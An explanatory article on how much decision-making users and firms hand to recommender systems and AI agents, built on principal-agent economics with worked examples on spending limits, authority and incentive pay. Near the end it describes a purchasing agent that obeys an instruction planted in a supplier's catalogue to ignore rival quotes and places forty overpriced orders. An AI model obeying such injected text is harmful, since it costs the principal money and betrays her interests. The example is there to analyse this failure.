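# Delegating decisions to AI recommender systems: trust, monitoring and how much control users cede

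## What is handed over when a system recommends or decides?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what they will click, watch, rate or buy. Streaming services, shops, news sites and social networks all use them. The nearest equivalent at work is a decision-support system, which gives an employee or official a score, price or proposal to accept or overrule. More recently, companies have begun to offer AI agents, which can take actions such as buying or booking as well as give advice. These agents are built on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. All of these systems take over part of the work of deciding. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each used their own methods to study how large that part is and whether the user still makes the decision in practice.

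The basic terms come from economics, where people developed them to describe managers and employees. A principal is the person or firm for whom a decision is made, and who can grant or withdraw the right to make it. An agent is the person or machine that decides or acts for the principal, so a ranking program can be an agent in this sense without being an "AI agent". A decision right is the recognised power to settle a choice, including the power to overrule someone else's proposal. Delegation passes some of that power to someone or something else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from splitting a job into smaller jobs, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result.

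### From a ranked list to an agent that pays

Someone choosing a film for Friday evening might scroll through a ranked list, accept a title the service has highlighted, let the next film start by itself, or tell an AI agent to rent something and pay for it. The level of automation doesn't fully describe how these options differ, because a decision has several parts and a person can hand over some without the others.

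Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the decisions of organisations into four stages. Initiation is the making of proposals. Ratification is the choice of which proposals go ahead. Implementation is carrying them out, and monitoring is measuring how well the deciders performed and rewarding them accordingly. Fama and Jensen put initiation and implementation together as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". Applied to the film, the stages fall out like this:

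| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who approves | Who carries out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | The recommender | The viewer, by picking a title | The viewer, by pressing play | The viewer, while watching |
| Preselected default | The recommender, with one title already highlighted | The viewer, by confirming it | The viewer, with the same button | The viewer, while watching |
| Autoplay | The recommender | The viewer, only by failing to stop it | The service | The viewer, if she is still paying attention |
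| AI agent, approval for each purchase | The agent | The viewer, on seeing the title and price | The agent, with her card | The viewer, before paying and afterwards |
| AI agent, spending limit | The agent | The viewer, once and in advance | The agent, with her card | The viewer, afterwards, from a record of purchases |

Unlike the list, the default makes accepting a film easier than refusing it, though the change is trivial for a viewer who knows what she wants. Autoplay goes further, because doing nothing now counts as approval. The viewer keeps her full right to decide, since she can press stop at any moment, but unless she does, the same software proposes the film, approves it and starts it.

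Fama and Jensen hypothesised that where the people managing decisions do not bear much of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive give management and control to different people. A recommender loses nothing when a viewer wastes an evening, so by their reasoning someone else should ratify its choices. This applies their hypothesis loosely, since they were writing about other people's money in large corporations, partnerships and nonprofits, and a viewer may sensibly decide that a bad film is not worth guarding against.

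When money is involved, the system's recommendation is again separate from the user's decision, at least at first. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for a limited number of paying subscribers in the United States. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* that the agent helps choose the item and completes the checkout, while the user can review the goods and the total cost and approve the purchase with a fingerprint or Face ID. OpenAI also plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits or conditions for particular products. That would hand over much more control, because the user would approve only a rule, and the agent could then buy things she had never seen.

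A system can guess someone's taste correctly without having her permission to act on it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) recommends scoring accuracy and permission separately, since a system can rank the right item first and still overreach by buying it. How much people should delegate also depends on the purchase. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) arrange decisions on a spectrum from reordering printer paper to planning a honeymoon.

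### Keeping the last click

In the first row of the table, the recommender only proposes, and the viewer approves, carries out and checks the choice. She seems to have handed over very little.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a reason to doubt this. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome and often lies with whoever holds the information. Shareholders formally control the board of directors, but top executives may dominate it in practice, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. A superior in such a chain can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but if she knows little about the alternatives, she does better to let it stand because her own choice might well be worse. Real authority can therefore pass to the subordinate without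 any change in the rules.

Now suppose the film service holds 5,000 titles and the screen shows 20. The viewer's formal authority covers all 5,000, since she could type any of them into the search box. Before she looked, though, the ranking had removed 4,980. To overrule it she would have to know of a film that is not on the screen and have some reason to expect that she would like it more, and that is the information she lacked when she opened the service. One crude way to measure the division of labour is to count halvings. Getting from 5,000 films to 20 takes about eight of them, and getting from 20 to one takes a little over four, so the software has done roughly two thirds of the narrowing before the viewer does anything. (The count treats every film as an equally live option. Many of the 4,980 were never in the running, which makes it too harsh on the recommender. It also ignores the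 order of the 20, and in that respect it is too kind.)

A user who makes the final click may still have ceded most of the real authority, though not always. Someone who arrives knowing which film she wants, types in the title and watches it has kept both the final click and the real authority. When she chooses from recommendations instead, the system may have learned her taste so well that the 20 films it offers are the ones she would have shortlisted herself with a free week and the full catalogue. She would still have lost some control, but harmlessly, and she could not easily tell that case from a worse one. *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two imbalances. Users see the recommendations but not how the system arrived at them, and they can usually do little about the system except accept what it offers.

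When an AI agent returns one recommendation, or a finished booking, users don't see even a shortlist of the options it considered. In *The Evolution of Digital Search*, Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) point out that people using an ordinary search engine open links, compare sources and catch some of the mistakes. An agent's users might still be able to call up the list of options for an audit, but Rothschild and colleagues expect that they typically would not.

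### How a recommender learns what to show

Most recommenders are learned systems, which means that their behaviour, including what they select for each viewer, comes from training on data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules.

A recommender system learns from a log of what it showed each viewer, what she clicked, how long she watched and any rating she gave. Engineers fit a model to this log by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until it can predict fairly accurately, from a person's history and a title, what the person did. According to Abdollahpouri and colleagues, the field's first decade focused largely on human judgements and actions such as ratings or clicks. The Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve a film service's predictions, scored entrants by root-mean-square error. This is the square root of the average of (*p − r*)² over all ratings, where *p*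 is the predicted rating and *r* the actual one. Squaring makes a few large errors count more than many small ones. As smartphones spread, designers moved towards signals that people give without meaning to rate anything, such as clicks, scrolling, purchases and time spent on an item.

The service uses its predictions to compute a score for each title, then sorts the titles by score. Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 20 per cent chance of starting one film, which she would watch for 90 minutes, and a 50 per cent chance of starting another, which she would watch for 30 minutes. The expected viewing times are 18 and 15 minutes. A service that ranks by viewing time would put the first film on top, while one that ranks by clicks would put the second on top, even with the same predictions. Neither viewing time nor clicks measure how glad she would be to have seen the film. Both are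 proxy objectives, which are measurable targets that stand in for what the principal wants.

The viewer then reacts to the new list, the service logs her reaction, and the next round of training begins. The log holds reactions only to what the service displayed. A film ranked four-hundredth that nobody scrolls down to gets no clicks, and unless the engineers deliberately show some low-ranked titles, the model gets little evidence that would move it up. The arrangements in the table also affect what the log records. A film that started by autoplay and kept running because the viewer was in the kitchen can look much like a film she chose, unless the engineers record the difference and use it.

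It also means the viewer does a little monitoring in Fama and Jensen's full sense, which includes measuring and rewarding performance. If she gives up on a film after ten minutes, she has judged the proposal and sent back a small penalty. The people who run the service decide how much that penalty counts.

### Trust, reliance and monitoring

"Trust" has several meanings, but here it means a willingness to be exposed to another's decisions without full power to watch or control them. Reliance is the observed act of following or delegating to a system. The two often occur together, but a viewer can rely on autoplay without having formed any opinion of it, and a shopper who would trust an agent may be unable to use it because the shop blocks it. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent shortly after its release, according to The Indian Express. It is therefore hard to infer trust from records of what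 people did, or to predict what they will do from a questionnaire about trust.

Monitoring means checking an agent's conduct or output, before or after it takes effect. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's proposal when a check reveals a problem. Tomašev and colleagues note that monitoring can be continuous, periodic, or triggered by specific events. They also list features of a task that affect how much monitoring it needs, including how easily someone can verify the outcome and whether anyone can undo it. For example, an email the agent has sent is harder to undo than a draft.

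Checking a system's decisions takes effort, which limits how much delegation is worthwhile. Rothschild and colleagues argue that if a user has to inspect every decision, the efficiency gained by delegating is lost. Delegating at all therefore requires some willingness to go without full verification. How much is sensible is a separate question. Tomašev and colleagues speak of calibration, by which they mean matching the trust placed in an agent to what it can do.

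Much of the information systems research on these questions goes back to Baird and Maruping's *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021). They argued that theories of how people "use" software treated it as a passive tool, which no longer described some software. They proposed delegation as a better frame, with the person and software together as the unit of study. As Svensson and Keller summarize the framework in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a delegator transfers rights and responsibilities to a proxy, which accepts them. Appraisal comes first, when one party assesses the other's assets and abilities, often against its own. Distribution is the transfer itself, made either outright or after some negotiation, and it may include rules about how to do the task. Coordination includes monitoring progress and revising the rules, and it can take the delegator's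 time and attention. A traveller goes through all three when they consider whether an agent can compare fares properly, tell it to book a nonstop return flight under $500, and read through the itinerary.

Baird and Maruping use "delegation" for both the tasks people hand to software and the tasks software hands to people. *Task delegation from AI to humans* examines the second kind. Baird and Maruping write that such software can "assume responsibility" for tasks, which is true if it means that the software now has the job. Svensson and Keller add that the human usually has to answer for the result.

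### Who is the principal?

A principal is the party on whose behalf a decision is made and who can grant or withdraw the right to make it. When an employee makes a decision, the manager normally meets both conditions. With software, different parties can meet each condition, so it matters which relationship one has in mind.

The hardest case is a viewer using a streaming service's recommender. The viewer is a principal for her own evening, since the film is for her and she can ignore the list or cancel the subscription. But she did not appoint the recommender and cannot retrain it. The platform appointed it and can retrain it, so the platform is the principal for the ranking itself, and the same software serves two principals. Rothschild and colleagues say that in conventional search with ranked results, no part of the system has to act on the user's behalf, and the user is her own advocate.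 Much the same is true of a feed.

When a firm buys a decision-support tool, the firm is the principal, and the employee who reads the tool's output is already its agent. A bank that gives its loan officers a credit score therefore has two agents working on each application, the officer and the scoring system, and must decide which one prevails when they disagree. The applicant is not a principal, even though the decision is about him. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to such firms, arguing that a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off.

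Park's main concern is the model's vendor, one level further up. If the tool runs on a commercial language model, the vendor has already trained that model towards values it chose. The firm can adjust its prompts and workflows, and its staff can rephrase their questions and judge the answers, but neither can change that training. Park calls this "stacked delegation". The managers remain accountable for their decisions, even though an outside company has partly fixed the range of decisions they can make. Park leaves aside firms that host a model themselves and control its training, which are in a different position.

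Personal AI agents come closest to fitting both halves of the definition. The user gives the instructions, the money is hers, and she grants authority explicitly, on a settings page. Walmart's "Agent Profiles", described in The Indian Express article *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, let a customer authorise a particular agent, set a spending limit or insist on approving each transaction, track the agent's purchases separately from her own, and revoke its access at any time. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* proposes that users judge such an agent by whether it stayed within the goals, limits and permissions they gave it, as well as by the quality and speed of the result.

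The user is seldom the only one who influences her agent. The company that supplies it trained it and can change it. An agent sent to a shop may well start from the shop's own recommendations. In that case, the customer has delegated to software that chooses from a list whose order the seller controls.

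## When does it pay to let a better-informed agent decide?

A customer needs a laptop but knows almost nothing about them. The right one for her work costs between $1,000 and $2,000, and as far as she can tell, every price in that range is equally likely. A shop assistant could work out the exact right price after a few questions, but he earns commission and would like her to spend $200 more than that, whatever it is. She can choose for herself, ask his advice and then choose, or let him choose for her.

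Economists call the $200 a preference gap, the difference between what an agent would choose and what the principal would choose with the same information. She can choose for herself without the assistant's knowledge, or let him choose and accept the gap. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the formal study of this tradeoff to Bengt Holmström's work in 1977. The laptop problem is a numerical example of the simplest version of his model.

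### Advice, delegation and a spending limit

On a scale where 0 stands for $1,000 and 1 for $2,000, the right price, *θ*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the customer spends *y*, her loss is (*y* − *θ*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The assistant's loss is (*y* − *θ* − 0.2)², because he would like her to spend 0.2, or $200, more than the right price. She cannot remove this conflict of interest by paying him according to how well he chooses.

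If she ignores him, her best choice is the middle of the range, 0.5. Her expected loss is the average of (0.5 − *θ*)² over all values of *θ*, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

She could ask him instead. If she believed whatever price he named, he would name one $200 too high. If she knew this and subtracted $200, he would add $400. She therefore can't trust an exact figure, but she may be able to trust a vaguer report. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a biased adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Here there can be at most two intervals. Suppose the assistant says "a basic one will do" when *θ* is below 0.1 and "you need something better" otherwise. On hearing "basic" the customer spends 0.05, the middle of the lower interval, and otherwise she spends 0.55, the middle of the upper one. When *θ* is exactly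 0.1, the assistant would like her to spend 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both amounts, so he is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.1 he prefers to say "basic", and above it he prefers the other message, so he has no reason to lie. Her expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061. His advice helps only a little, because nine times in ten he tells her she needs something better.

If she hands him the card, he always spends 0.2 too much, so her loss is 0.2² = 0.040. Even though the assistant is biased, she does better by letting him decide than by listening to him and deciding herself.

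She could also give him the card with a limit of $1,800, or 0.8 on the scale. He then spends *θ* + 0.2 when *θ* is below 0.6, and 0.8 when it is higher. The lower range adds 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to her expected loss, and the upper range adds the integral of (0.8 − *θ*)² from 0.6 to 1, which is 0.0053, for a total of 0.029.

| Arrangement | What she spends | Expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
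| Chooses alone | $1,500 | 0.083 | $289 |
| Takes his advice, then chooses | $1,050 or $1,550 | 0.061 | $247 |
| Lets him choose freely | The right price plus $200 | 0.040 | $200 |
| Lets him choose up to $1,800 | The right price plus $200, or $1,800 if that is less | 0.029 | $171 |

(The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, turned back into dollars.)

Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), found that a principal should delegate the decision rather than take advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. In the laptop example, advice carries some information when the gap is below $250, but free delegation does better throughout that range. Between $250 and about $289, the assistant's advice is worthless, but his decisions are still better than her guess. Above that, she should rely on her own guess if free delegation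 is the only alternative. For a yes-or-no decision, the difference between advice and delegation can disappear, because if the principal always follows the advice, the adviser is in effect making the decision.

### Why the limit works

The spending limit never leaves the customer worse off than free delegation. If the right price is below $1,600, the limit changes nothing. If it is above $1,600, the assistant would have overspent by $200 without the limit, and with it the error is at most $200 and usually less. In that range the customer makes less use of the assistant's information, since he spends $1,800 whether the right price is $1,650 or $1,950. But $1,800 is what she would have chosen herself if she knew only that the right price was between $1,600 and $2,000.

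Ball and Gao's condition is that the best limit equals the choice the principal would prefer knowing that the agent has reached it. If the limit starts to bind at *θ̂*, the agent wants *θ̂* + 0.2 in that state, while the principal prefers the average of the states above *θ̂*, which is (*θ̂* + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives *θ̂* = 0.6 and a limit of 0.8. A limit of 0.7 or 0.9 would raise the loss to about 0.032 or 0.031, so a customer who sets it slightly wrong loses little. A larger gap calls for a lower limit. At a gap of $500, the best limit is $1,500, the amount she would have spent without any help. At any smaller gap, she should give the agent some discretion.

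Holmström proved that the best grant of authority in this setting is an interval, in which the agent may choose anything up to some point. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended the analysis to many more cases and showed that an interval remains best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. The spending limits that companies now offer with AI agents are intervals of this kind, but they help only when the user's and agent's preferences differ over price. A limit of $1,800, for example, does not stop an agent from favouring one manufacturer within that budget.

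The customer also has to keep her promise to accept the assistant's choice. When he comes back with a $1,500 laptop, she can infer that the right price was $1,300, and she'd like to send him back for a cheaper one. If he expects that, he will bring her a $1,700 laptop instead, and his choice becomes strategic advice again. The result of 0.029 therefore depends on her accepting a choice she knows is $200 too high. Dessein found, similarly, that keeping a right to veto the agent's choice typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, contrary to the common intuition that a veto can only help. The spending limit avoids this problem because she sets it before she hears anything from him, so his proposal can't influence it.

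A principal who deals with agents repeatedly has more reason to keep a promise not to overrule them. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, studied a principal who faces a series of short-lived agents and can gain a reputation for leaving their decisions alone. They found that when the agents' bias is small, the best arrangement is to let them make any decision up to a set limit.

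### When the agent has to find out first

The assistant knew the right price without any effort. Many agents must work to learn more than the principal knows, so she must consider whether her rules give them a reason to do that work.

In Ball and Gao's model, the agent chooses how hard to investigate, and his effort determines the probability that he learns the state. If he learns nothing, he picks whatever looks best to him on average. When his bias is small, the principal does best to forbid the highest choices and also those around the agent's favourite uninformed choice. In the laptop example, an assistant who has asked no questions would pick $1,700, so the customer might forbid prices near $1,700. If he finds out that the right price is $1,400 or $1,800, he can still get close to what he wants, but if he doesn't investigate, he can no longer pick his favourite guess. The rule looks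 absurd if you see only the list of permitted prices, and it sometimes forces a choice that both of them regret. Ball and Gao also found that under some conditions the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because when their favourite guesses differ, she gives up less by forbidding his.

Aghion and Tirole, whose distinction between formal and real authority appeared in the previous section, asked whether the principal should keep the right to overrule the agent. Their principal and agent face several projects that look identical at first, and at least one is so bad that nobody would pick without knowing more. The principal learns what all the projects are worth with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and both can raise their chances by working harder. The principal's favourite project gives her *B* and the agent *βb*. The agent's favourite gives him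 *b* and the principal *αB*. The numbers *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how much each side likes the other's choice.

If she keeps the right to overrule, the agent's investigation matters only when she has learned nothing herself, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. An extra unit of *e* is therefore worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. If she gives up the right, he always gets his favourite when he is informed. When he isn't, he follows her suggestion if she has one, which is worth *βb* to him, so the extra unit is now worth (1 − *βE*)*b*. With *E* and *β* both at one half, his reward for finding out rises from 0.5*b* to 0.75*b* once he knows she cannot overrule him. In exchange, she gets *αB* instead of *B* when both are informed, which is the only case where the formal right to decide affects the outcome.

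The principal's own knowledge can therefore hurt her as well as help her. A manager with too many subordinates to watch will approve some bad projects, but her subordinates will also show more initiative because they expect her to be uninformed. Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a certain sense, the best organisations always run with overloaded managers. They distinguish this from ordinary policing, such as checking for embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like and more checking makes the agent behave better. More checking can make an agent's discoveries worthless to him if his job is to discover what should be done.

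They also found that an agent may tell a principal less if she can use the information to overrule him. If he expects to find his own favourite project and would get little from the one she would choose, he will withhold anything that helps her investigate. An agent who holds the decision right doesn't have this reason to withhold information, because she can't overrule him.

Principals can therefore be expected to delegate decisions that matter a great deal to the agent and little to themselves, and to keep those they already understand well, since doing so loses little of the agent's initiative. Aghion and Tirole suggest that this fits how companies divide decisions, often leaving short-term purchasing to divisions and keeping bargaining with unions at headquarters. They offer this as casual evidence, not as a test.

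In a halfway arrangement, which they call contingent delegation, the agent can act without asking, and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. She will reverse it only when the stakes are high enough to justify that cost, so the agent keeps most of his reason to investigate. A customer has roughly this arrangement when she lets an agent buy things that she can return at her own expense.

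Whether intervention demotivates an agent depends on its purpose. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) opens with the example of Steve Jobs at Apple, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. Apple's designers often described his involvement as motivating. In the paper's model, the agent looks for an idea, and the principal then investigates whether it is good. Her investigation can hurt him if she rejects an idea he would have liked, but it can also help him by stopping one that would have failed for both of them. When their interests are close and the extra information is valuable, he works harder because he knows she will examine the result. Delegation could then reduce his effort, since she has less reason to investigate a decision she no longer controls.

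The disagreement with Aghion and Tirole is about whether the principal's effort replaces the agent's or complements it. If she searches for her own alternative, what she finds makes his work redundant, but if she tests his proposal, she may make his work more valuable.

### A human and an AI compete for authority

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans keep Aghion and Tirole's model but replace the principal's own investigation with an AI. One of their examples is a long-haul truck driver, who may want to go too fast or pass through a friend's town for lunch, but can handle unusual roadworks better than the software. Another is a hiring manager, who may want to discriminate, but can observe things about an applicant that are not on the CV.

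In the hiring example, the AI identifies the best applicant for the company with probability *E*, its reliability, and without effort. The manager finds the applicant he likes best with probability *e*, and the effort lowers his utility by *e*²/2. If *B* and *b* both equal 1, *α* equals 0.8 and *β* equals 0.5, the company's ideal applicant is worth 1 to the company and 0.5 to the manager, and the manager's favourite is worth 0.8 to the company and 1 to him. Leaving the job empty is worth nothing to either. The company decides who has the final say, and the manager then decides how hard to look.

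If the manager has authority, he hires his favourite when he has found one and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion if there is one. The payoffs are:

- company: 0.8*e* + (1 − *e*)*E*
- manager: *e* + 0.5(1 − *e*)*E* − *e*²/2

The manager increases his effort until its marginal benefit, 1 − 0.5*E*, equals its marginal cost, *e*, so he chooses *e* = 1 − 0.5*E*.

If the AI has authority, the company hires the AI's choice when it has one and otherwise accepts the manager's:

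- company: *E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)*e*
- manager: 0.5*E* + (1 − *E*)*e* − *e*²/2

Now the manager's search matters only when the AI has come up with nothing, and he stops at *e* = 1 − *E*.

| AI reliability *E* | Manager's effort if he decides | Manager's effort if the AI decides | Company's payoff if he decides | Company's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
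| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.692 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0.908 |

At a reliability of 0.3 the company should leave the decision with the manager, although the AI never favours the wrong applicant on purpose and he sometimes does. Putting the AI in charge would get the company its ideal applicant 30 per cent of the time instead of 4.5 per cent, but the manager would search less and the job would stay empty twice as often. At 0.7 there is less left for him to contribute and the AI should decide. The two payoffs are equal at *E* = 2/3. (The working paper also prints a closed-form condition that would, with this effort cost, give the AI authority at every level of reliability. That contradicts the paper's own payoff functions, and Athey and colleagues appear to have inverted a ratio in it.)

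The manager's effort falls even when he keeps the final say. He can fall back on a decent suggestion from the AI, and the better that suggestion is for him, the less he minds failing to find anyone himself. With *E* at 0.3, his effort drops from 1 to 0.85. The company loses 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 from his reduced searching and gets back only 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 from the AI.

So a free and perfectly loyal AI can make the company worse off. Without any AI, the company gets 0.8. With the AI in charge, it gets more than that only if 0.8*E*² exceeds 0.6*E*, which requires a reliability above 0.75. With the manager in charge, the threshold is 0.8, but at that level the AI should be deciding anyway. If reliability is between 2/3 and 0.75, the company does best to switch the AI off, though if it has to use the AI, it should put the AI in charge.

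This last result is more fragile than the one about who should decide. With an effort cost of *e*²/2, a manager who has no AI to fall back on chooses *e* = 1 and finds his favourite applicant every time, so almost any help would look bad by comparison. If the effort cost doubles to *e*², he finds someone only half the time without an AI, and the company's payoff is 0.4. Adding an AI of reliability 0.3 and leaving him in charge raises the payoff to about 0.51, and every further improvement in reliability raises it again. The point at which authority should pass to the AI stays at 2/3, because doubling the cost halves his effort under both arrangements. A company might reasonably conclude that a mediocre AI is dangerous mainly where the people working with it were already thorough.

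### Should the company want a better AI?

Athey and colleagues show that a principal always gains from a more reliable AI if the human agent's aims are far enough from hers, or if his effort does not respond much to the AI's reliability. Otherwise, she may prefer a less reliable AI than the best one available. They sort AI into four types by who holds authority and whether the principal wants the AI to be more reliable.

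The two ordinary cases are replacement AI and augmentation AI. Replacement AI is highly reliable and largely unbiased. It makes the final decision, and the company trains it with the aim of eventually doing without the human. Augmentation AI is weaker and works beside a well-aligned human whose effort hardly depends on the AI. The human makes the final decision, and the company welcomes every improvement to the AI.

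In the case of unreliable AI, the system holds authority because the humans are poorly aligned and the technology is fairly good, but the company still needs human effort for the cases the AI cannot handle. If that effort falls sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, the company deliberately chooses a less reliable system. This does not happen in the hiring example with the numbers above, where the payoff is always highest either with no AI or with the best one available. It does happen if the manager cares twice as much about the result, so that *b* is 2. With the AI in charge, he makes full effort until its reliability reaches 0.5, where the company gets 0.9. At a reliability of 0.7, his effort has fallen to 0.6 and the company gets only 0.844. The company gets more than 0.9 only when reliability exceeds 0.875.

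In antagonistic AI, the strangest of the four cases, the company leaves the decision to a well-aligned human but gives him an AI whose suggestions he dislikes, because his effort drops sharply when the AI offers him an acceptable alternative. Suppose that half of the hiring system's suggestions are now applicants worth 0.6 to the company and nothing to the manager. At a reliability of 0.3, the manager's effort rises from 0.85 to 0.925 because he is keener to avoid being left with one of them. The company's payoff rises from 0.725 to 0.758, even though the AI's suggestions are now worse for both of them. The company would still have done better with no AI in this example, so the bias undoes only part of the damage. If the manager would sometimes fail even at his best, a disliked AI could leave the company better off than with no AI, because it provides a fallback without tempting him to stop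 looking.

It's hard to imagine a company openly ordering such a system, and Athey and colleagues present the four types as possibilities, without reporting a case of any of them. They also argue that the type of AI affects which training data is useful. A replacement AI may need data from repeated experiments, while a company training an AI to augment its staff may be more tolerant of records of past human decisions. For an antagonistic AI, the valuable data would be about what the staff dislike.

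### What the principal has to know

The customer could set the right spending limit because she knew that the assistant's bias was exactly $200. If the bias were really $400 and she still set the limit at $1,800, her expected loss would be 0.088, slightly more than if she ignored him. The hiring company likewise knows *α*, so it knows how much it loses when the manager gets his way. Cases where the bias is unknown need a different analysis.

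Athey and colleagues also assume that everyone knows how reliable the AI is. If the AI has authority, a manager who believes its reliability is 0.7 when it is really 0.3 will put an effort of 0.3 instead of 0.7 into looking for applicants. This mistaken belief, which a persuasive salesman could create, is enough on its own to lower the company's payoff from 0.692 to 0.468.

The basic model from Athey and colleagues also makes the AI's failures unusually easy to spot. The AI either knows the value of every option or knows nothing, and when it knows nothing the human can step in. An AI that ranks the wrong applicant first with its usual confidence gives the human no sign that they should. The version with bias allows for bad suggestions, but assumes the principal knows how often they occur. The basic model also assumes that any answer the AI finds is the option the company likes best, which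 leaves out the difficulty of giving the AI the right objective. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty.

The case for leaving authority with the human depends on him searching harder when he has it. If he would search equally hard either way, the effort term drops out, and the AI should have the final say whenever *α* is below 1, because the company would get its ideal applicant more often and lose nothing. Experiments on whether reviewers put in less effort alongside a capable system are therefore directly relevant. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the agent does not respond to money, so only authority can motivate him. A company that could reward its hiring manager for how well recruits turn out would have less need to let him decide.

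## Why does the usual account of agent effort fail for learned systems?

Most employers can motivate people with pay as well as authority. The economic theory of paying agents assumes that agents dislike effort and that enough money will make up for it.

Suppose a company hires a buyer to find cheaper suppliers. If he puts in effort *e*, he saves the company an average of *e* thousand dollars a week, and the effort costs him the equivalent of *ce*²/2 thousand dollars, where *c* = 1. He will take the job if the pay covers that cost. If the company can see how hard he works, it asks for *e* = 1, the point beyond which extra effort would cost him more than it saves the company. It pays him $500 a week for this and keeps the other $500.

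Usually the company sees only the savings its buyer achieves, which also depend on luck, since a supplier may go bankrupt or steel may get cheaper. The buyer can therefore make little effort and blame the market, a problem economists call hidden action or moral hazard. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) analysed how the principal, here the company, should respond. The company has to tie the buyer's pay to a noisy signal of effort, so the buyer carries some of the risk.

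In the simplest version, the buyer receives a fixed sum plus a share *s* of the measured savings. The noise in the savings has variance *σ*², and *r* measures how much he dislikes risk. Each unit of effort now earns him *s*, so he chooses *e* = *s*/*c*. The company has to compensate him for both his effort and his risk, so it picks the share that maximises

*s*/*c* − *s*²/(2*c*) − *rs*²*σ*²/2

The first term is the savings, the second is the cost of his effort, and the third is the cost of the risk. The best share is 1/(1 + *rcσ*²). With *r* = 2 and *c* = 1, the results are:

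| What the company can measure | Buyer's share | Effort | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort itself | None needed | 1 | $500 |
| Savings, with noise *σ*² = 0.25 | 2/3 | 2/3 | $333 |
| Savings, with noise *σ*² = 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $167 |

Cutting the noise from 1 to 0.25 doubles the agent's share, the agent's effort and the company's gain, which is a good reason to spend money on measurement. But the calculation only holds for an agent who dislikes effort and does more of it for a larger share.

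### Who bears the cost of trying harder?

The formula is harder to apply when the buyer is an AI agent. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) describes a version of ChatGPT that performs about 175 billion calculations to choose each word, one for every connection in its network. It does as many for an easy word as for a hard one. Whoever runs the machines pays for the electricity and chips, so the program itself has no *c*. It has no obvious *r* either, and if *r* is zero, the formula gives a share of 1. That makes sense for a human who doesn't mind risk, who can keep all the savings and pay a fee for the job. It is hard to say what it would mean for a program that has no use for money.

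Reward affects learned systems mostly before anyone uses them. During training, engineers score a model's outputs, and high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model then stays the same until someone trains it again, so a bonus for this week's savings has no effect on next week's. Training rewards determine how the system behaves, whereas the buyer's share compensates him for work he would rather not do.

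Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that incentive pay has no effect on an artificial agent because it has no interests of its own. They present this as their synthesis of the theory, not as a finding. They also argue that the agent's decisions can still diverge from the principal's wishes because nobody can write the objective down completely, the agent may act on information the principal never sees, and the principal sees the results without the steps that led to them.

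Their example is a purchasing agent that compares suppliers' quotes and places orders. One morning, a supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. A lazy human buyer might overpay by as much, and a share of the savings might make him work harder. But the agent is as diligent on the last order as on the first, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why it overpays.

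Dowding and Taylor argue that when software chooses on a user's behalf, what looks like shirking comes from a gap between the user's preferences and the system's representation of them. A user may believe she is choosing action films, but her choices may be easier to predict from pictures of flames, smoke and damaged buildings. The two descriptions fit nearly the same titles until the catalogue changes, when the system may start offering her documentaries about volcanoes.

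### Counting tokens

An operator can record everything software does, so software might seem to be the easy case in the first row of the table. A language model's log can show how long it ran and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it read and wrote. A principal could pay for those directly if they measured how carefully the system had worked.

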